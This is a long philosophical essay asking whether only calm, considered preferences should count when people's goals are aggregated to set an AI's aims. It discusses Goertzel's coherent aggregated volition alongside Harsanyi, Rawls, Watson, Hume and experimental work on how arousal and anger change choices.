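# Reflective and Unreflective Preferences: Should Only Calm, Considered Goals Count When People's Goals Are Combined?

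## What is being combined when people's goals are aggregated?

Preference aggregation means turning what many people want into a single ranking of outcomes or a single set of goals. Voters do this when they elect a parliament, and theorists have studied how to do it well since the Marquis de Condorcet wrote about voting in 1785. More recently, some AI researchers have proposed using it to decide what a powerful AI system should aim at. One reason is fair procedure. As Seth Baum explains in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), people should have a say in decisions that affect them, so a few programmers should not write their own ethics into a machine that everyone has to live with. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funded *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a paper on collective consent, as part of a project on aggregating people's safety preferences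 for AI systems.

Any method of combining people's goals has to start from what each person wants, and people want different things at different times. Suppose Nora, who runs a bakery, finds out one evening that a rival has been telling her customers there are rats in her kitchen. She is furious for hours, and wants to see him bankrupt and his family out of their house. By the next morning, she still wants the rumour to stop and would like an apology, but she would be horrified to hear that someone had acted on what she wanted the night before. Anyone combining Nora's goals with other people's has to decide which of these wishes to count.

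One answer is that only the goals people hold in a calm, considered state of mind should count. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested a rule like this in a few sentences of his 2010 blog post *Coherent Aggregated Volition*. Whether the rule is a good one depends mainly on two questions he didn't address, which are what makes a state of mind considered and why goals held in that state should have more authority than people's other goals.

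### Some terms

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, and a *goal* is an outcome the person aims at. The two are closely related. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), a paper on whose goals AI systems should serve, points out that social scientists often describe an agent's goals as an ordering of outcomes. *Aggregation* is any rule that turns many people's goals into one set of goals or one ranking.

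Economists often represent a person's ranking by giving each outcome a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. This works only if the ranking meets certain conditions. For example, she must be able to compare any two outcomes, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. Nora might meet all the conditions in both the evening and the morning, but her ranking differs between the two, so no single ordering describes both. A request for Nora's preferences therefore has to specify a time or a state of mind.

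A *hot state* is a temporary condition, such as rage, craving or terror, that strongly changes what a person wants. Mania, a period of abnormally high mood and energy that occurs in bipolar disorder, is also a hot state. A *reflection filter* is a rule that includes in the aggregation only the goals people hold in a *reflective frame of mind*. For now, that phrase stands for whatever state is supposed to give a person's goals their authority.

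### Goertzel's method

Goertzel was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be. Goertzel thought this too uncertain. He used "volition" more plainly, to mean roughly whatever a person chooses, so Nora's evening wish is as much a part of her volition as her morning one. His alternative, coherent aggregated volition (CAV), is to find one consistent set of goals and beliefs close to the sets people already have.

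CAV includes beliefs because goals make little sense without them. Nora wants to ruin her rival because she believes he started the rumour. If her landlord started it, her goal of punishing whoever did it applies to him instead, and a record that said only "ruin the rival" would misstate what she wants. Goertzel calls a goal and belief set a "gobs". One person can hold several gobses, each to some degree, and a gobs may contradict itself. CAV can therefore include both what Nora wants in the evening and what she wants in the morning.

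To run CAV, one needs the gobses of everybody in the population and a way of measuring how far apart any two of them are, which Goertzel calls a gobs metric. People may disagree about the metric as well, though he expects them to disagree less about it than about their goals. A computer then searches for a gobs that does as well as possible on four criteria:

- logical consistency, so that its goals and beliefs do not contradict one another;
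- compactness, meaning that it has a short description;
- average similarity to the gobses in the population;
- the amount of evidence that supports its beliefs.

Similarity alone would not be enough, because views that are each consistent can combine into an inconsistent one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives the standard case. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, and by law she is liable if and only if the contract forbade an act and she did it. The first judge thinks both things are true. The second thinks the contract forbade the act but she never did it, and the third thinks she did it but the contract allowed it. Majorities therefore hold that the contract forbade the act, that she did it, and that she is not liable, which is inconsistent even though each judge's own views are consistent.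 Copying one person's goals would not avoid the problem either. In *Metagoals Endowing* (2024), Goertzel wrote that human goals are so ambiguous and changeable that a precise copy of any particular set would probably not be coherent.

Compactness rules out another kind of useless answer, such as a list of everything eight billion people want with all the exceptions written in. The evidence criterion applies to beliefs, so a gobs that includes Nora's accusation scores worse if there is good evidence that her rival did not start the rumour.

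Goertzel acknowledges that this leaves a great deal open. He does not specify how to measure evidence, which logic to use for testing consistency, which model of computation to use for measuring compactness, which algorithm should do the searching, or how to trade the four criteria against each other. One could give each criterion a weight, or look for a Pareto optimum, a solution that can't be improved on one criterion without making it worse on another. To choose the metric, he suggests a second round of the same procedure, which would search for a metric that is compact and close to those people already use. He thinks a third round would be overkill.

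The way of averaging is open too, and here it is easy to see what hangs on the choice. Goertzel mentions a "p'th-power average". If each person $i$ has one gobs $G_i$, and $d(G,G_i)$ is its distance from a candidate $G$, one can write the average distance as

$$D_p(G)=\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(G,G_i)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

and look for the candidate with the lowest value. With $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ grows, the people furthest from the candidate weigh more, until in the limit only the most distant person matters. Computer scientists who merge conflicting databases choose between similar rules, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with three friends and a birthday. Two of them want to give a book and a dinner, and the third wants to give neither. Count one unit of distance for each present on which a plan departs from a friend's wishes.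 Giving both puts the friends at distances 0, 0 and 2, while giving only the book puts each of them at 1. The ordinary average favours giving both (2/3 against 1). With $p=2$ the single present wins, since the squared distances add up to 3 against 4. The switch comes at a $p$ of about 1.58. No fact about the friends fixes that number, so whoever sets it is deciding how much the odd one out should matter.

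Goertzel sees this openness as an advantage. He offers CAV as a recipe for a family of goal systems, and he expects different groups to argue for different settings. His criteria leave out the strength of people's desires. A reader, Ed Porter, commented that a desire very important to a minority should sometimes outweigh a milder one in the majority, and Goertzel agreed that a fuller write-up would have to discuss such points. Strength matters a good deal for hot states, because if intense wishes count for more and nothing else changes, Nora's evening wish may well outweigh her morning one.

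CAV might drop the evening wish anyway, if it is unusual enough. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) imagine Bob Jones, who often has a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. Yudkowsky's method would leave out the desire to kill because of Bob's aspiration. CAV would leave it out because few people share it and it fits badly with the rest of human values. (Goertzel and Pitt also renamed CAV "coherent blended volition", because readers kept taking it for an average of everyone's views. In a blend, each party has to agree that enough of the essentials of its own view survived.) CAV therefore protects fairly well against odd wishes but poorly against common ones, such as wanting to hurt someone who has wronged you. If enough people's gobses contain that wish, a combined gobs with some taste for revenge could lie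 closer to the population's than one without.

### The reflective frame of mind

Goertzel checked CAV against a list of desirable properties for a superintelligence that Roko Mijic, another participant in the debate over Yudkowsky's proposal, had recently drawn up:

- *Meta-algorithm*: the AI gathers most of its goals from human minds while it is running, and programmers write few of them in beforehand.
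- *Factually correct beliefs*: the AI uses its superior knowledge to modify preferences that rest on false beliefs.
- *Singleton*: there is only one superintelligence, and it takes control of the entire future.
- *Reflection*: the preferences of individuals or groups undergo reflection and revision, in the style of John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they fit together.
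- *Preference aggregation*: the preferences of a whole group go into one combination.

Goertzel liked the first and the last two requirements on the list. He saw no need to decide yet about a singleton. He wanted a bias towards factual correctness that would not always override people's attitudes, because it is hard to tell how someone who has adapted their goals to a false belief would react to losing it. He said CAV meets the spirit of the requirements on gathering goals from people, facts and aggregation. It does not explicitly include reflection, which he had just called a good requirement.

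His repair changes only one of the four criteria, "average similarity to the various gobses in the population", so that it counts only the gobses "displayed by individuals in the population when in a reflective frame of mind". He says this "might be wise", and his one reason is that it would keep out gobses from people "in the throes of rage or mania". The average would then include Nora's morning set but not her evening set.

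He also calls the repair "fairly weak" and says it falls far short of the deep reflection in Yudkowsky's proposal. That seems right, because the filter only selects among sets that Nora actually has and improves none of them. If she wakes up calm but petty and wrong about who started the rumour, the filter accepts a set with both of those flaws.

Separately, Goertzel suggests teaching people to reflect more on their goals and beliefs before anyone applies CAV. He thinks this would surely be a good idea, though it leaves the definition of CAV unchanged. A filter ignores part of what people want, whereas teaching may change what they want before CAV counts all of it. He does not make CAV depend on such teaching. In the comments, he doubts that education would greatly raise humanity's collective intelligence, and he thinks a powerful AI running CAV could produce something valuable even if people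 became no more rational or consistent.

Goertzel names two conditions that don't count as a reflective frame of mind, but he never says how anyone would recognise one that does. Nora might or might not qualify at midnight, when she has stopped shouting but is still composing letters to the man's bank in her head. The method of collecting gobses also matters. In 2010 Goertzel had brain scans in mind, but two years later Goertzel and Pitt suggested more ordinary methods, such as asking people questions, watching how they respond to hypothetical scenarios, and analysing their reactions to news on social media. The last method would pick up many of Nora's reactions from that evening.

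So the meaning of "reflective" is another free parameter, and probably a more contentious one than the choice of search algorithm. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's views cannot avoid deep normative commitments and only moves them elsewhere, often where they are hard to see. Goertzel's amendment is an example, because it looks like a technical adjustment to an average but contains a judgment about which of a person's selves should represent her.

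### People, states and contents

A reflection filter discards what Nora wanted while she was in a particular state, but it keeps her in the aggregation and does not exclude revenge as such. It is easy to confuse with two other kinds of exclusion. One excludes certain people, for instance by giving no say to anyone as vengeful as Nora. The other excludes goals with certain contents, such as every wish to ruin somebody, whoever has it and in whatever mood.

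Seth Baum uses the term "standing" for the question of who counts. Some people would exclude psychopaths and serial killers, but then somebody has to define "antisocial", and ideas about madness have changed a great deal over the centuries. Excluding children under 15 would remove about a quarter of humanity. The question of which of a person's states should count belongs under what he calls "measurement", the procedure for finding out what each person values. His example there is an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. A self-driving car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that asks her how she ought to drive will save energy. Either result could be taken as her true view. She may be calm while speeding, so excluding states such as rage and mania would still leave conflicts of this kind within a person.

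A reflection filter selects goals by the state of mind in which people hold them, not by their content. A man who has calmly planned for ten years to destroy a former business partner, fully aware of the consequences, passes the filter, while a woman who is furious about a famine and wants the grain trucks sent tonight may not. The filter is therefore the wrong way to keep malice out, and anyone who wants it mainly for that purpose would do better to argue openly for a rule about malice.

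In practice, states and people are harder to separate, because excluding a state can amount to excluding a person. Seth Baum points out that designers must settle standing and measurement before the process begins and can't leave them to the AI. Their decisions about measurement include when to measure. Nora will be calm by morning, so a survey that discards her evening answers can ask her again. But someone in a manic episode that lasts for weeks may have given no other answers by the time the survey closes, and discarding those answers would then exclude that person entirely.

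## Why leave out what people want in rage or mania?

If ignoring what someone says during a long manic episode can leave that person with no say at all, there should be a good reason for ignoring it. Goertzel gives rage and mania as examples but gives no reason for excluding them, probably because most readers already feel that people are more themselves when calm.

Moral philosophers have appealed to that feeling for centuries. The Anglican clergyman Joseph Butler wrote in *Fifteen Sermons* (1726) that "in a cool hour" we can't justify virtue, or any other pursuit, to ourselves until we are convinced that it will make us happy, or at least not unhappy. Butler is describing reflection on what a way of life is worth to the person living it, so it might make Nora more prudent about her rival without making her any kinder to him.

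David Hume challenged the idea thirteen years later, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He argued that reason alone can't oppose a passion, although moralists had long told people to let reason defeat passion. He thought that what people call reason in these struggles is usually a calm passion, so quiet that they don't notice it as a feeling. His examples include kindness to children, but also resentment. Calm passions can be strong too. Hume says that once a passion has become "a settled principle of action", it directs conduct with hardly any agitation, whereas a "momentary gust of passion" causes a lot.

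On this account, Nora's wish the next morning for an apology is as much a passion as her wish to see the man ruined. A reflection filter counts one passion and leaves out another, so its defenders can't just appeal to the superiority of reason. They have at least five other arguments. Some support leaving hot wishes out, but others only support giving them less weight or correcting the beliefs behind them.

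### Error

People in a rage jump to conclusions and reason badly, so what they want may rest on mistakes. The economist John Harsanyi built this idea into his version of utilitarianism in 1977. He held that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good or bad for that person, but he meant their true preferences rather than their manifest ones. *Manifest* preferences are the ones that appear in behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless logic or "strong emotions that at the moment greatly hinder rational choice". *True* preferences are the ones the person would have with all the relevant facts, after reasoning as carefully as possible, and "in a state of mind most conducive to rational choice". Harsanyi wanted social utility to depend on true preferences.

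Suppose that on the evening Nora hears about the rats, she is furious, is wrong about who started the rumour, and hasn't thought about what happens to a family that loses its house. Harsanyi would change all three and ask what she would want then. Perhaps she would want her landlord to apologise. Harsanyi would count the corrected wish in place of her evening one, rather than just leave the evening one out.

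Goertzel's filter doesn't correct mistakes, but it makes some sense as a rough substitute for correction, because people probably make fewer mistakes when they are calm. However, it also removes angry wishes that involve no mistake.

Now suppose the rival did start the rumour, and Nora has thought through his bankruptcy in detail and still wants it. Of Harsanyi's conditions, only the one about her state of mind could change her wish, and it is hard to say what error that would correct. Harsanyi thought that when a person wants something that is bad for him, the want must conflict with his own preferences "at some deeper level", but he gives no way of telling which level is deeper. Similarly, when people's choices break the rules of rational choice theory, many economists treat the deviation as a mistake and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without it. In *Preference purification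 and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that this assumes a rational agent inside each person, whose preferences would appear if the psychology were removed. Without Nora's anger, there might be no definite fact about how much punishment she thinks the rumour deserves.

Harsanyi later dropped the condition on state of mind. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), he counts *informed* preferences, the ones a person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for a drug that won't work on it. Ron's informed preference is for the drug that will work, regardless of his mood. Harsanyi also required preferences to be genuine, so he excluded the apparent preferences of people whose mental illness drives them to compulsive acts, such as washing their hands over and over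 all day.

Mania doesn't fit this category well, since a man who empties his savings account to stage an opera during a manic episode may feel enthusiasm rather than compulsion. Ordinary rage isn't an illness. So the argument from error mostly supports correcting false beliefs and bad reasoning, whatever the person's mood. It supports excluding a wish only when nobody can work out what the corrected wish would be.

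### Reliability

One might distrust everything people want in a rage without finding a mistake in any particular wish, just as one can distrust a thermometer that hangs in the sun without knowing the true temperature. John Rawls reasoned this way about moral judgments. He based his theory of justice on *considered* judgments, those in which our moral capacities are most likely to work without distortion. He set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, a defence of a modified version of his approach, adds tiredness and drunkenness to the sources of distortion.

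But much of Rawls's filter makes no sense for preferences. His *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) lists seven conditions for a considered judgment. The judge must be safe from any consequences of the judgment and have nothing to gain by it. The case must be a real conflict of interests, and the judge must have looked into the facts and given all sides a hearing. The judge must feel certain and must not be consciously applying an ethical principle. Finally, the judgment must be stable, meaning that competent judges decide similar cases the same way at other times and places.

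Rawls wrote these conditions for people deciding between competing interests, while Nora is reporting her own interests. She stands to gain from nearly everything she wants, so a rule against self-interest would throw out most of her goals, including keeping her bakery open. The ban on hypothetical cases would rule out one of the methods Goertzel and Pitt suggest for collecting goals. And requiring certainty would favour what Nora wants in the evening, when she has no doubts.

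Even for moral judgments, philosophers disagree about whether to filter at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* contrasts Rawls's view with one on which people may begin from all their judgments, because later fitting judgments and principles together may change the bad ones. Goertzel's average has no step in which people reconsider, so there is more reason to be careful about what goes into it. The filter could still be lenient. Lenman (2015), in *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology*, reads Rawls as leaving out frightened or upset judgments only if we no longer stand by them once we have calmed down, which means setting them aside until the person has had a chance to confirm them.

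Statisticians rarely discard unreliable measurements. When they combine several noisy measurements of the same quantity, they usually weight each one by the inverse of its error variance. If Nora's evening reports scatter around her real view with four times the variance of her morning reports, they would combine one of each by giving the evening report a fifth of the weight and the morning report four fifths. A weight of zero would be right only if the evening report contained no information about her real view. If anger always made her harsher by a similar amount, they would do better to subtract that amount. The argument from reliability therefore supports a lower weight, or a correction, more than exclusion.

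It also assumes that there is one real view for both reports to measure. The thermometer in the sun is wrong about the air, but if Nora wants her rival bankrupt, it isn't obvious what she is wrong about. Lenman discusses a related problem for moral judgments. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath had argued that Rawls's method has no credibility without some independent reason to trust its starting judgments. Lenman answers, following Bernard Williams, that the aim is to find moral rules a group of people can accept and live by together. For that purpose, the starting judgments must be the group's own, but they don't have to be correct in some ultimate sense. One could say the same about preferences, but then the complaint about Nora's evening wish would be that it isn't really hers, rather than that it is unreliable.

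### Ownership

Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) explains how people can want something that isn't what they really want. He describes a squash player who is losing humiliatingly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Even at that moment, the player sees no value in the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. In other cases, people value what they desire, but the desire is stronger than the value they place on it.

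Watson was writing about free action, but both kinds of case also matter when combining people's goals. If Nora is like the squash player, a count of what she values should leave out her evening wish. If she does think her rival should suffer for what he did, and anger has only made her want it too much, the count should include the wish but give it less weight.

She may differ from the squash player, since at nine in the evening she would probably say that the man deserves to lose his house. Watson allows for this by saying that some desires may "color" a person's judgment while they last, so that the person calls the desired thing good only during that time. He therefore identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that the person would state, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

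Harry Frankfurt had given a different account of ownership in 1971. People want some of their desires, and not others, to move them to act, and Frankfurt called these wants second-order volitions. A heroin addict who wants his wish to quit to override his craving has sided with that wish, which on Frankfurt's view makes it more truly his. Frankfurt's account doesn't mention calm, so Nora could be enraged and also want her rage to move her, perhaps because she is tired of letting things go.

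Watson objected that second-order volitions are just more desires, so adding them to a conflict doesn't explain why any of the competing desires should have special authority. Frankfurt had already replied that a person can commit so decisively to a desire that no further question arises, but Watson found this arbitrary. One can similarly ask Watson why the cool moment should have authority. He answers that a person's values make up the standpoint from which that person judges everything else, and that nobody can step outside all of their values at once. This is a good reason to give authority to a person's values, but a weaker reason to think that a cool moment always brings them out.

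Watson's own examples show that whether a person values something or merely desires it doesn't depend on how calm they are. A woman who grew up believing that divorce is always wicked may still calmly recoil from it when she no longer sees any reason to stay married. A reflection filter would let that aversion through, though on Watson's account she doesn't value staying married. A strong appetite can also be part of something a person values. Watson points out that people value eating and sex largely because of the appetites involved, and would think they had lost something if the appetites disappeared.

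Mania is harder still, because it can last for weeks and come with a whole outlook on life. Someone whose values change during a manic episode may have two standpoints. Watson is inclined to think that when such a split is severe enough, having more than one standpoint amounts to having none. If so, the argument from ownership can't determine which set of values to use.

Letting considered values decide everything could also be a mistake. In *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, Raibley (2013) holds that it is good for people to realise the goals and relationships they strongly and stably identify with. One objection he considers is that a person's values can conflict with their physical and emotional needs. Suppose Nora calmly values being forgiving, forgives everyone, and is miserable. Her fury may be the only evidence that her considered goals don't suit her.

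Even a wish that Nora disowns can matter because it may make her suffer. Watson notes that the suffering caused by an unsatisfied desire gives a person a reason to get rid of the desire, whether by satisfying it or by taking a cold shower. A system that ignored Nora's wish to ruin her rival could still consider her distress that evening and try to relieve it.

Of the five arguments, this one makes the best case for exclusion, but only for wishes that the person places no value on when calm. We need experiments to find out whether people disown what they wanted in a hot state, since we can't tell from how strong the wish was.

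### Transience

Nora's fury lasts a few hours, and her rival's family could be homeless for years. It seems wrong to let such a brief state decide an outcome that lasts so much longer, especially if nobody can undo it.

One way to make this precise is to weight each wish by how long the person holds it. Five hours is less than a tenth of one per cent of a year, so the evening wish would count for almost nothing, but it wouldn't be left out entirely. The rule also ignores whether the person was calm. A manic episode that lasts eight weeks would get about 15 per cent of the year's weight, and a grudge nursed all year would get full weight. Someone who saw clearly for ten minutes that her career was a mistake would get next to no weight for that insight.

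Some of what people want in a brief state matters only while that state lasts. A woman in agony after an accident wants morphine now, and her wish may last only until the injection works. Nobody would dismiss it because she doesn't want morphine during the rest of the year. The brevity of a state is a reason to discount a wish only where the outcome outlasts the state, so it can't justify excluding everything a person wants in that state.

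Some theories of welfare avoid comparing different times. Harsanyi measures how well someone's life is going by their present preferences, which avoids the problem of changing preferences. But the result then depends heavily on when the preferences are measured. If a survey reaches Nora at nine in the evening, it records her evening preferences, and unless someone corrects them, they alone determine how well her life is judged to be going.

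A defender of stability might answer that people want to live by goals they can stand by over time. Lenman says this of himself and suspects it is true of almost everybody, but he adds that rationality does not require it, so someone who would rather live by the moment has not made a mistake. For people who do want stability, the natural remedy is to wait. Asking Nora again before anyone acts would take account of both her anger and her next thirty years, but such a delay is sometimes too long, as it would be for the woman who needs morphine.

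### Manipulation

The last argument is about what other people would do if they knew that wishes like Nora's counted, and it doesn't depend on any fault in the wish itself. Counting what people want in rage would give everyone a motive to enrage others. Hume observed that if we want to push a man to some action, it is usually "better policy to work upon the violent than the calm passions".

Such reasoning fits naturally into Harsanyi's theory. He was a rule utilitarian, which means he judged an action by the rule it follows and a rule by the results of having it. He insisted on assuming that everybody knows the rule, so that the results include its effects on their incentives.

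Suppose Nora's town is combining its residents' goals to decide whether her rival may keep his market stall, and a third baker wants him gone. An hour before the survey, the third baker tells the rival's supporters that the rival has been poisoning their bread. Let a calm resident add 1 to the side she favours, and let an enraged resident add $w$ to the side she favours while angry. Each supporter who turns against the rival in anger moves the margin by $1+w$, because the rival's side loses 1 and the other side gains $w$.

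If rage counts in full, $w$ is 1 and the margin moves by 2. If a reflection filter excludes rage, $w$ is 0 and the margin still moves by 1, because the rival has lost a supporter. Exclusion therefore only halves the reward for this kind of provocation. It may even create a new kind, because people can now gain by enraging their opponents about anything, just to get their answers excluded from the survey. The reward falls to zero only if the angry answer is replaced with the resident's own calm answer, from before or after the rage.

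Calm people can be manipulated too. Lenman imagines being morally disturbed that someone often cycles to work, then learning that a hypnotist has made him feel disgust at the word "often". (Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt used this kind of suggestion in a 2005 experiment.) He would surely take the judgment back, or at least stop endorsing it. The useful question here is whether a person would keep a wish after learning where it came from. Nora could ask this about her anger as well. If she found that the third baker had provoked it for his own profit, she might well change her mind about the rival. But if the rival really had lied about the rats, learning where her anger came from would give her no reason to.

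The danger of manipulation is a good reason not to give full weight to what people want in rage in a one-off survey, but it is a better reason to ask them again. It justifies excluding those preferences entirely only when people can't be asked again, and even then some of the incentive to manipulate them remains.

### Calm malice

The claim that it is wrong to want to hurt people is not part of any of these arguments. Harsanyi accepted it, but dealt with it separately. After replacing people's manifest preferences with their true ones, he excluded any that were clearly antisocial, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He refused to count these even when the person who held them was fully informed, careful and calm, which made them true preferences by his own definition.

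Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences because he thought utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of general goodwill. Goodwill towards one person, however strong, can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else out of spite. Harsanyi says a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of their personality doesn't.

Excluding malicious preferences resembles a reflection filter, since both exclude part of a person and keep the rest. People also tend to describe the two together. *Human Welfare*, a review in the London Review of Books of a collection on utilitarianism, reports that the editors use "idealisation" both for correcting preferences that rest on faulty information and for purging them of malice. But a man who, during a manic episode, wants to give everything he owns to strangers bears nobody any ill will, so only a filter on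 states of mind would exclude his wish. That filter would let calm malice through, and such malice needn't involve ten years of plotting against a former partner. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes laboratory games in which people make others worse off at their own expense, and distinguishes this from punishing someone who has broken a social norm. A player who harms others out of envy may be calm.

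Excluding preferences by their content has its own problems. Leonard Nelson, an earlier German philosopher, had a theory that ignores all illegitimate interests, which would include antisocial preferences. Harsanyi noted that Nelson gave no clear criterion for which interests are legitimate, and left that problem for another occasion. Harsanyi's own list of antisocial preferences includes resentment, although some resentment is a fitting response to a real wrong. Butler's cool hour and Hume's calm resentment suggest that waiting for people to calm down won't settle which preferences to exclude either.

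### Counting every desire

Some philosophers would reject both kinds of exclusion. Ralph Barton Perry, whom Watson quotes as an opponent, held that anything someone takes an interest in has value for that reason alone. He used "interest" to mean any attitude for or against something, including liking, disliking, desire and aversion. On this view, the squash player's wish to hit his opponent gives the injury some value. J. J. C. Smart, whom Harsanyi cites as opposing the exclusion of malice, held that even a sadist's pleasure is bad only because of its effects.

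People who think this way don't want to let Nora ruin her rival. They expect her wish to be outweighed by the rival and his family's strong desire to keep their house. They can also argue that weighing her wish is more honest than filtering it out, because everyone can see what outweighed it. A filter removes the wish before the weighing starts, based on the judgment of whoever decided what counts as calm.

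Whether the wish loses depends on how we measure its strength. Harsanyi's method measures it by the risks people will take. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000, the prize must matter to her at least a thousand times as much as the $5. Suppose that in the evening Nora would accept a one-in-ten chance of losing her bakery in return for the certain ruin of her rival. His ruin must then matter to her at least a tenth as much as the bakery does. If fifty people are as angry as she is, their wishes together count for at least as much as five bakeries. If each of the four people in the rival's household stands to lose something that matters as much as a bakery, their wishes count for only four, so the angry wishes prevail and the family loses its house.

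Someone who counts every desire has to accept that result or find a way to block it. A reflection filter would block it here, but only because the fifty people are angry. If they calmly wanted the same thing just as strongly, the sum would be the same, so the objection is to adding up malicious desires.

But anger affects the measurement. By morning Nora wouldn't risk her bakery at any odds to ruin the man. Her evening gamble may show how much she wanted his ruin, or mainly that anger made her reckless with things she cares about. If it was mostly recklessness, even someone who counts every desire should give her evening wish less weight than the gamble implies, but still count it.

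## How far do rage and mania change what people want, and do they disown it later?

Nobody can tell from Nora's evening gamble alone how much of it was desire and how much was recklessness. Most experiments on hot states have the same problem. They record what people do or say they would do, and a change in either could come from a new belief or a new goal. An angry woman may think she is sure to win, or she may have come to care more about hurting him than about her shop.

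The case for a reflection filter depends on rage and mania changing people's goals, and on people rejecting the new goals afterwards. If only their beliefs change, correcting those beliefs would be enough. If people still stand by what they wanted in a hot state, it is hard to justify excluding those goals on their behalf.

### The hot-cold empathy gap

People in one state tend to mispredict what they will want in another. The economist George Loewenstein calls this the *hot-cold empathy gap*, and it runs in both directions. *The Heat of the Moment* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006) mentions two experiments. In one, hungry people predicted more enthusiasm for spaghetti at breakfast than people who had just eaten did. In the other, people predicted how much thirst would bother them if they were lost without food or water, and those about to exercise thought it would bother them less than those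 who had just exercised did.

Researchers asked heroin addicts on maintenance treatment how much they would value an extra dose a week later. Those who had just received their regular dose valued the extra one about half as highly as those who answered before receiving theirs. The extra dose was a week away for both groups, so the difference came from how they felt when they answered.

This supports the argument for a filter in one way. At nine in the evening, Nora will probably overestimate how long she will want her rival ruined, so she is a poor judge of what she will want next year.

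But it also makes her a less reliable critic of her own anger the next morning. A patient who has just had his dose may dismiss what he wanted an hour ago because he no longer feels how bad the craving was. Ariely and Loewenstein raise a similar worry about judges and jurors, who are usually calm and may punish sexual offenders too harshly because they underestimate how arousal would affect their own decisions. They add that this can't justify sexual exploitation. When people later disown what they wanted in a heated state, that is evidence against the wish, but they may have forgotten what the state was like.

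### Sexual arousal

Ariely and Loewenstein recruited 35 male undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, who took laptops home and answered questions on a scale from 0 ("no") through 50 ("possibly") to 100 ("yes"). Eleven men answered only in their ordinary state. The other 24 answered both in their ordinary state and while masturbating to erotic photographs, when they could answer only while they rated their own arousal at 75 or more out of 100. Their two sessions were at least a day apart, and the main results compare these men's answers in the two states.

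| Question (shortened) | Not aroused | Aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Would you encourage a date to drink to improve your chances of sex? | 46 | 63 |
| Would you keep trying after your date says no? | 20 | 45 |
| Would you slip a woman a drug to improve your chances? | 5 | 26 |
| Would you always use a condom with a new partner whose history you didn't know? | 88 | 69 |
| Can a woman get pregnant if the man withdraws? | 92 | 92 |
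| Can a good friend give you a sexually transmitted disease? | 86 | 89 |

The last two rows matter most here. The men knew as much about the risks when aroused as before, but were less willing to guard against them. Ariely and Loewenstein conclude that arousal changed how the men traded off sex against safety and decent treatment of a partner, which is a change in preferences rather than in factual beliefs.

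The men were answering "Would you" questions, though, so they were predicting their own behaviour. A man whose answer moves from 20 to 45 may want something different, or he may have become better at predicting what he would do in that situation. Ariely and Loewenstein suspect that the aroused answers are more accurate, but they couldn't check this because they didn't observe any behaviour. They also considered whether arousal just made the men more honest. In that case, answers to the embarrassing questions should have moved more than answers to the innocuous ones, but they moved by similar amounts.

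Twelve of the men answered a third time, when they were again unaroused, and their answers were statistically indistinguishable from their first ones. If any of the shift remained, it was too small to detect in a comparison of twelve people. But this doesn't show that the men disowned what they had wanted, since a person can stop wanting something without rejecting the fact that he wanted it. Nobody showed them their aroused answers and asked whether they stood by them.

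*Love on the Brain*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, tested both men and women and added groups that were angry, amused or in a neutral mood. Arousal again affected sexual decisions, but less than in the 2006 study. This supports the direction of the original result but suggests that the 2006 estimate of the effect was too large. Impulsive people also reported riskier decisions.

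### Anger

Rage is harder to study, because experimenters can't ethically make people as furious as Nora was. The psychologist Jennifer Lerner and her colleagues usually ask people to write about something that made them angry, or show them a film scene of bullying, so their results are about moderate anger.

In *Rage and reason* (Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), 106 students watched a scene in which a man beats up a helpless teenager. Beforehand, the experimenters told some of them that the man had later received an appropriate punishment, others that he had escaped punishment on a technicality, and the rest nothing about his fate. Another 27 students saw no film. All the students then took part in what they thought was a separate study, where they judged four unrelated people whose negligence or recklessness had hurt somebody.

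The film made all three groups about equally angry. But the angrier students judged the negligent people more harshly only in the group of 29 who thought the attacker had escaped punishment. In that group, differences in anger accounted for about half of the variation in harshness, compared with 3 per cent or less in each of the others. So how much anger affects people's judgments of others seems to depend on whether they think somebody has dealt with the wrong that made them angry.

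A much larger set of experiments provides similar evidence. *Investigating the Causal Effects of Anger on Costly Third-Party Punishment* reports eight studies with 3,328 participants, who played a game in which one player divides money unfairly with another and a bystander can pay to punish the unfair player. In five of the studies, the researchers first made people angry by having them imagine or remember something unrelated to the game. These people punished no more than people in a neutral mood.

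In the other three, the anger came from the unfair division itself, and it did increase punishment. Two of these compared taking a lot from the other player with giving them little, when both left the same final split. Participants were angrier about the taking and punished it more, but this isn't conclusive, since they may have punished it more simply because taking seemed worse. The last study is better evidence because every participant faced a player who had taken an unfair share, and those told to intensify their feelings punished more than those told to stay neutral.

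These results suggest that anger is mostly a response to a particular wrong, rather than a general bias that makes people harsher towards anyone. Nora's wish to punish her rival is probably excessive, but it contains information about a grievance that nobody has dealt with. A filter that discards the wish may lose some of that information. How much it loses depends on how much the grievance still affects what she wants the next morning.

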